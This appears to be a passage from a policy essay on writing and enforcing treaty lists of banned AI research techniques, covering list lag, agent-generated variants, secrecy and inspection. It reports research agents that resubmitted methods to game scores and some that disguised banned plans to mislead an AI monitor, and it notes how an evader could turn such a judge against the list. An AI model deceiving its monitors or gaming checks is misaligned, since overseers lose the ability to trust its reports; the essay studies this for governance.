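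The declared task creates a different problem, because a company could say that its reinforcement learning was only for mathematics, which sounds like a single subject, and later use the same method to train a general reasoning model. The sixth test has a similar flaw, because researchers already know how to tailor grant applications to their readers. The fifth test would require a finished system for the testers to try.

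Intent is another possible qualifier. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt, asked whether fuzzy definitions are much of an obstacle, since a murder conviction also depends on what the killer intended and believed. Among other things, the essay suggests making it illegal to pay someone if the job description explicitly mentions making AGI. Companies would quickly rewrite their job descriptions, but Benson-Tilsen argues that a law people can evade would still slow the research, because most researchers want to publish and to do work that their society accepts. The lawyer replies that courts can tolerate mistakes in murder cases because one wrong verdict doesn't end civilization.

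### The five cases compared

The table applies the four sample entries as written, without the extra entry for fixed-memory layers. For the epidemiologist, "missed" is the right result.

| Case | Result | Property | Family | Narrowed field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Unclear: estimated gains run from 1.1 to 1.9 | Caught: multiplies gradients by a matrix | Missed: uses no scores | Caught, once tested on a large enough language model |
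| State-space hybrid | Unclear: the gain may be 1.3 or 1.6 | Missed: not an optimizer | Missed: not a way of scoring outputs | Caught, once large enough |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Missed: pretraining loss doesn't show it | Missed: works with any optimizer | Caught: a program supplies the scores | Unclear: the company may declare mathematics as its task |
| FlashAttention | Missed: saves time but hardly any FLOP | Missed: doesn't change the optimizer | Missed: uses no scores | Unclear: faster code may not count as a new method |
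| Epidemiologist's method | Missed: trains no language model | Missed, thanks to "neural networks" | Missed: trains no language model | Missed: not a neural network |

For the property and family entries, all ten cells are clear, but each entry covers only one case. The narrowed field covers two cases and might cover two more. The effect-based entry is worded closest to the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't definitely cover any case.

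A drafter could combine the entry for fixed-memory layers with the property and family entries. Together they would cover the first three cases without restricting the epidemiologist. FlashAttention would need an entry that mentions training time. But these entries were written with hindsight, and nobody knows which property the next important method will have.

### A layered list

Drafters could use both kinds of entry by prohibiting the techniques they can describe well and only monitoring the field around them. The MIRI drafts already divide restricted research into controlled and prohibited tiers, but they use the same wording for both. A layered list would word each tier separately, putting the property and family entries in the prohibited tier and the narrowed field in the monitored one.

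If the prohibited tier had named only curvature methods when Muon's inventors began testing it on language models in 2024, they would have had to register the experiments. Officials could then have seen the results and prohibited Muon before any large developer used it.

That only helps if officials see the results before the public does. Muon set records in public contests where people share their code. Scher considers requiring researchers to submit controlled work for review before publishing it, and notes that they would have to change their habit of working in public code repositories. The November treaty would also have governments set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries of prohibited methods. A monitored field would therefore be much less open than machine learning is now, even for permitted work.

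The paperwork might be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If each person registered four projects a year and an official spent two hours on each project, the conference attendees' projects would require about 310 full-time reviewers and the company staff's about 22. Delay could be a bigger problem, because a researcher may try several ideas in a week. Scher suggests automating the first review, but warns that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. Governments could also misuse the monitoring for political repression, and a register of promising new methods would be an obvious target for spies.

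The earlier invented example of 1,000 projects gives a rough idea of when monitoring is worthwhile. Suppose again that monitoring does a tenth as much harm as a block, but that officials recognize only some of the 13 extra relevant projects that the field-level entry covers. The layered list beats the narrow prohibition alone if a miss is at least this many times as bad as a wrongful block:

| Share of the 13 that officials stop in time | Break-even ratio |
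|---|---|
| All | 3 |
| Half | 6 |
| A quarter | 12 |
| A tenth | 30 |

Banning the whole field had a break-even ratio of about 30. Monitoring is therefore no easier to justify than a ban if officials recognize only one relevant project in ten, even though monitoring harms each innocent project far less.

Governments could also ration research in the monitored field. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log how they use their chips and sort the work into capabilities research and everything else. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. They think auditors could keep the error in these figures to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If officials misclassified a harmless project as capabilities research, it would count against the company's allowance but might still go ahead.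 The remaining 20 percent could still produce another optimizer like Muon, which is acceptable in a plan to slow AI down but not in a treaty that tries to hold capabilities where they are.

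## Can a detailed list be kept current and checked?

A layered list works only if officials can move a technique into the prohibited tier before it spreads. They also have to decide how much of the list to publish, and their inspectors have to be able to recognize a listed technique.

### How long a new technique stays off the list

The table shows how long seven techniques took to get from publication to a prominent large model.

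| Technique | Published | Used in | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 months |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 55 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | Llama 3, April 2024 | 11 months |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Jamba, March 2024 | 3 months |
| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 months |
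| Muon | Late 2024 | Kimi K2, mid-2025 | About 7 months |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 9 months |

The median is nine months. Human feedback took much longer, partly because the language models of 2017 were too weak to make useful assistants. All seven techniques succeeded, so the table omits the many others that officials would have had to consider and reject. A company can also use its own invention before publishing it, and a committee that relies on papers would learn of it only after it was in use.

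Control lists usually change more slowly than this. The first changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack. Britain's third definition of synthetic cannabinoids became law 25 months after the ACMD proposed it. The Wassenaar members took four years to amend their entry on intrusion software. A single agency can move faster. The DEA announced in November 2010 that it intended to ban five synthetic cannabinoids, and the ban took effect the following March.

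Suppose a treaty body revises its list once a year and stops accepting candidates three months before each revision. It would list a new technique 3 to 15 months after publication, depending on when in the cycle the technique was published. It would list half of all techniques within nine months and a third within seven, the time Muon took, but it would always be too late for techniques that took three months, like Mamba and GRPO. If it revised the list every quarter, with a one-month cut-off, no technique would wait more than four months.

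That assumes officials know at once which techniques matter. The early evidence for Muon came from speed records on small models. Officials who waited for a large test would have had about five months to act, between Moonlight and Kimi K2. Under the November draft treaty, the Director-General could restrict a technique within a day, so most of the delay would come from recognizing that the technique matters.

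These delays also come from a period when the research was legal. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. New techniques would then appear less often and spread more slowly, which would give a committee more time.

An entry can become outdated when people find new uses for an unchanged technique. Developers first adopted the optimizer Muon for pretraining. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested it in reinforcement learning on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. In one comparison at the largest size, a model trained with Muon learned earlier, but one trained with well-tuned AdamW did almost as well over the whole run. If the list prohibited Muon only for pretraining, officials would have to decide whether a result like that justified extending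 the entry to reinforcement learning.

### Variants from AI agents

AI agents can now propose a method, write the code and test it with little human help. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one such system in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, the group of fixed-memory designs that includes Gated DeltaNet, and found 105 designs that the researchers count as state of the art.

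A more recent project needed far fewer experiments. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up 16 agents using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave each a different scientific background, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a newer version of Gated DeltaNet. In 80 rounds they tested 63 designs on models with about 150 million parameters.

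The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a list of numbers, *c*, to the usual memory grid, *S*. Without the fading and some refinements, it does the following for each token:

c ← c + γ(v − c − Sᵀk)

S ← S + βk(v − c − Sᵀk)ᵀ

output = c + Sᵀq

The first line corrects *c* by a fraction γ of the error in predicting the new value. The second line recalculates the error with the updated *c* and uses *S* to correct what remains. The contribution from *c* is the same for every query, so *S* only has to store what differs between queries. An earlier version updated *S* first and did worse at retrieval, so another agent reversed the order. Liu and colleagues trained a version with 1.3 billion parameters, which beat Gated DeltaNet-2 and two other designs in every category they tested.

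Each of the 63 small tests took about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Together they took about 8.5 × 10²⁰, less than a tenth of the level at which monitoring of a single run would start under the MIRI treaty.

If the list named "Gated DeltaNet", officials would have had to decide whether each of the 63 designs was a variant of it or something new. The sample entry for fixed-memory layers would have covered all 63 without any new rulings, because the agents could change only the model's memory layers.

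The result is similar for optimizers. In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) had agents assemble optimizers from standard parts, such as directions, scaling rules and kinds of memory. Choosing one item from each of the five main lists gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 3,000 combinations, not counting step sizes, though many would be useless. AdamW, Muon and optimizers like Shampoo are special cases. The agents can also add new combinations to the vocabulary when the existing parts seem too limited.

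The agents' best optimizer, RS-MR, evens out the size of the rows in Muon's momentum, its running total of gradients, before it evens out the patterns. It then shrinks the update in blocks of the matrix where the momentum and the latest gradient disagree. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, its loss was 0.57 percent lower than Muon's, which corresponds to about 11 percent less computation by Qiu and colleagues' rule of thumb. One weakness of the comparison is that AdamW seems to have had poor settings, since its loss was 12 percent higher than Muon's, a much larger gap than in other studies. RS-MR keeps Muon's central step, so the property-based entry on multiplying gradients by a matrix would cover it.

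Even the people who run such experiments may not know whether the result is new. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an agent changed the optimizer Muon one feature at a time, and the resulting method finished about 5 percent ahead of the original and 8 percent ahead of AdamW in small tests. The researchers say they would need to search earlier work more thoroughly to establish which parts of the method, if any, are new. The agent labelled the method "NewMuon" in one chart and used a different name in another.

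Variants are already very cheap to produce. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes using agents to invent post-training methods that make small models less deceptive, less sycophantic or harder to trick. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all their runs, and each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a typical team of five cost at most $960, plus the chips, over the maximum run of 48 hours. Such a team produced roughly 150 methods that could be scored. An official who spent two hours on each would need 300 hours to review the team's two days of work.

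The agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours, although the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The experiment concerned safety training, so it provides little direct evidence of how fast agents can raise a model's general abilities.

Most of the 1,601 methods were not very original. Of the sycophancy methods, 98 percent trained the model on its own better answers, and 95 percent of the power-seeking methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO. A family definition would have covered nearly all of them. But when Chen and colleagues added an AI judge that rejected unoriginal proposals, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, higher than the human ideas scored in both cases. The novel methods did at least as well as the others on the tests the agents were optimizing for. Someone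 trying to evade a treaty could replace the judge's instructions with the published list and have it reject anything the list covered.

Some recent work produces no finished technique to list. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) let an agent rewrite the optimizer's code while the model was training. A small model for Amharic trained this way scored 81.11 on a test where lower is better, compared with 83.48 for the standard recipe. A conventional search for a better step size reached 80.89, and the agent improved that to 80.73, so most of the gain was available without the agent. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (doubleAI, 2026) also let an agent change the data, the training objective and the architecture during the run.

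When an AI agent rewrites the training code during a run, an inspector who approved the run in advance has not seen the code that will finish it. Enforcing a list of prohibited techniques would therefore require checking every version the agent writes. The problem is easier to handle under the November treaty's whitelist, at least above 10²² FLOP, because officials could refuse to approve any run in which an agent rewrites the training code.

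AI agents can still do only part of what a research laboratory does. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) of Epoch AI concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models often chose the right tasks and general methods but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to use. Officials who asked a model what to prohibit next would therefore get more help with entries that name fields than with entries that name techniques.

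AI agents can already produce variants of a named technique faster than a committee could list them. There is less evidence that they can find methods that fall outside a well-drafted definition of a whole family of techniques. Officials could test such a definition by having agents search for ways around it, but the agents might discover an effective method that nobody had known about.

### What a published list reveals

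Readers of a detailed list can learn which methods the authorities think work. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Scher cites this "born secret" doctrine as a precedent for controlling research ideas. The public law is broad, and officials use classification guides to decide which facts are secret. Marking a material or dimension as secret may reveal that it matters, so the government classifies some of the guides too. It has also published a list of facts that it no longer considers secret.

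Enforcing secrecy can also reveal the secret. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified material and interviews. The government argued that the article contained secret information, which indicated that Morland had got at least part of it right. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

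An AI treaty could copy the nuclear arrangement, with a broad public entry and a secret guide for inspectors. People need fair notice of what is criminal, so a court could punish only work the public entry covered, and the entry would have to be broad enough to cover everything in the guide. Researchers whose work fell under the entry but not the guide would need private rulings. A company could then submit a hundred slightly different optimizers and work out much of the guide from the rulings.

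The book's treaty depends on telling researchers the rules. Under *Article IX*, each country would create or empower an agency to keep in touch with people working near the restricted subjects and explain the categories to them. But if someone reported an accidental discovery through the treaty's secure channel and officials then added the technique to a public list, they would publish the discovery that the channel was supposed to contain.

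The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, another of Scher's precedents, offers a way around this problem. Under the act, the US government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret without announcing the order to anyone else. An AI authority could similarly send a detailed notice to the person who made a discovery, specifying exactly what was forbidden without revealing it to others. But a second inventor who never heard of the notice might find the same method and publish it.

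The harm a public entry would do depends on the method. Li and colleagues used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to compare 16 optimizers on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. A hidden project could repeat that test, so a list that named Muon in 2026 would help it very little. It would gain much more from an entry for a method whose benefit appears only in large models, because testing such a method would take far more compute. Officials would have the strongest reasons to keep those entries and any unpublished discoveries secret.

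### What inspectors would have to look at

Of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, eight are for finding secret projects, twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves, five concern the use of monitored chips, and three are for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher does not sort the mechanisms by type of entry, so the table is a rough attempt to do so.

| Evidence | Field-level entry | Technique-level entry |
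|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The title and abstract are often enough | Inspectors need the equations or the code |
| Employment records | Can show that a company has an optimizer team | Cannot show which optimizers the team is developing |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and signed statements | Managers and support staff may recognize a violation | Usually only people close to the work can |
| Chip activity, such as power use | Can help tell training from other uses | Does not identify the method |
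| Review of research code and training runs | Useful | Necessary |

Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward would attract more useful reports under a broad entry than under a narrow one. An accountant who sees payments for chips and the salaries of six optimizer researchers could report a violation of an entry covering "optimization methods", but would not know whether the team had violated a narrower entry covering only optimizers that use curvature.

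Narrow entries are probably also harder to check through signed statements. Scher suggests asking five or more employees from different divisions to declare that their organization is doing no restricted research. An employee in another division could probably sign such a statement if the list banned all optimizer research, but would have to take a colleague's word if it banned only second-order methods.

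How well chip monitoring works depends even more on a restriction's wording. If a treaty banned all new training, inspectors could use power draw and memory traffic to help distinguish training from running a finished model. Scher warns that most realistic restrictions would be harder to check this way. For example, a ban on one optimizer would be hard to check because Muon and AdamW could both be training the same transformer on the same text. For research on data, Scher suggests limits that someone can count or test, such as the share of AI-generated text or the subjects the data may cover.

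Inspectors need access to code to check compliance with a technique-level entry. Scher proposes that an AI system review the code at declared organizations and report only possible violations, so that inspectors never see trade secrets. The AI system would have to see all the code, resist attempts to trick it, and not sabotage the inspection.

Chen and colleagues built a small version of this. Before each experiment, an agent had to describe its method in writing. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, which banned copying from stronger models, among other things. Another compared the code with the description and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so any edit required a new review.

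After the runs, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating agents had simply resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan. None of those eight reached the top three for its task. The figures include only the cheating that the monitors caught. A company with a valuable optimizer would try harder to avoid detection than these agents, which Chen and colleagues note were not trying hard.

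Scher also suggests reviewing training on monitored chips for any new method relevant to frontier AI. Inspectors would compare the code with methods already known when the treaty began, so they would not need an up-to-date list of prohibited ones. A secret project could still develop an optimizer on a few hidden chips, but it would risk discovery if it used the optimizer on a large monitored cluster. The review would not help if the project had a large hidden cluster, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

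### Would reviewers agree with one another?

There appears to be no published study in which several experts sorted the same machine learning papers by whether they advance AI capabilities. The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

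In a study by Baig and colleagues, researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, overall agreement was 49 percent. It reached 68 percent only among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which accounted for 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then chose 92 pairs with a large difference in score and estimated 77 percent agreement on them. A treaty authority could not select its cases this way, because it would also have to rule on doubtful ones.

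AI models did worse. The best one, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and the others did about as well as chance. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5's result depended on how long it reasoned, and fell to 48 percent at a low effort setting.

These results probably overstate how hard it is to apply a list. Judging whether a proposal is good is partly a matter of taste, but a list entry can depend on a question with a definite answer, such as whether an optimizer multiplies gradients by a matrix. The TASTE results are a better guide to entries that depend on words like "significantly", which also require judging how much a project will achieve.

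Instructions to an AI reviewer can matter as much as the entry's wording. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognize unsound machine learning proposals. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3, an older model, caught 5.4 percent of the unsound ones and accepted every sound one. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6 percent but also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. An official could greatly expand what a treaty's list prohibits in practice, without amending it, by making a similar change to the AI reviewer's prompt.

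Measuring agreement on a real list would need some care, because most projects are harmless. Suppose two reviewers each flag a random 2 percent of projects. They will agree on about 96 percent of them (0.98² + 0.02²) without having read any. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers agree on 97 percent of projects, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.23. For the TASTE pairs, where chance agreement is 50 percent, κ was 0.06 at first and 0.54 for the final 92 pairs.

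Reviewing submissions would also take a lot of work. Four TASTE researchers judged each proposal, each spending about ten minutes on it, including discussion. If arXiv received 42,000 submissions in a month, giving every one the same attention would take about 28,000 hours, or a month's work for nearly 190 people. An AI reviewer that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of harmless papers would still produce about 420 false alarms a month.

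Most of those papers are about physics, mathematics and other subjects, so officials could set many aside by category, though they might miss an optimizer paper filed under mathematics. With a field-level entry, they could then decide many of the remaining cases from the abstract. With a technique-level entry, they would have to read the method in each paper that might qualify, and they still would not see research that companies don't publish.
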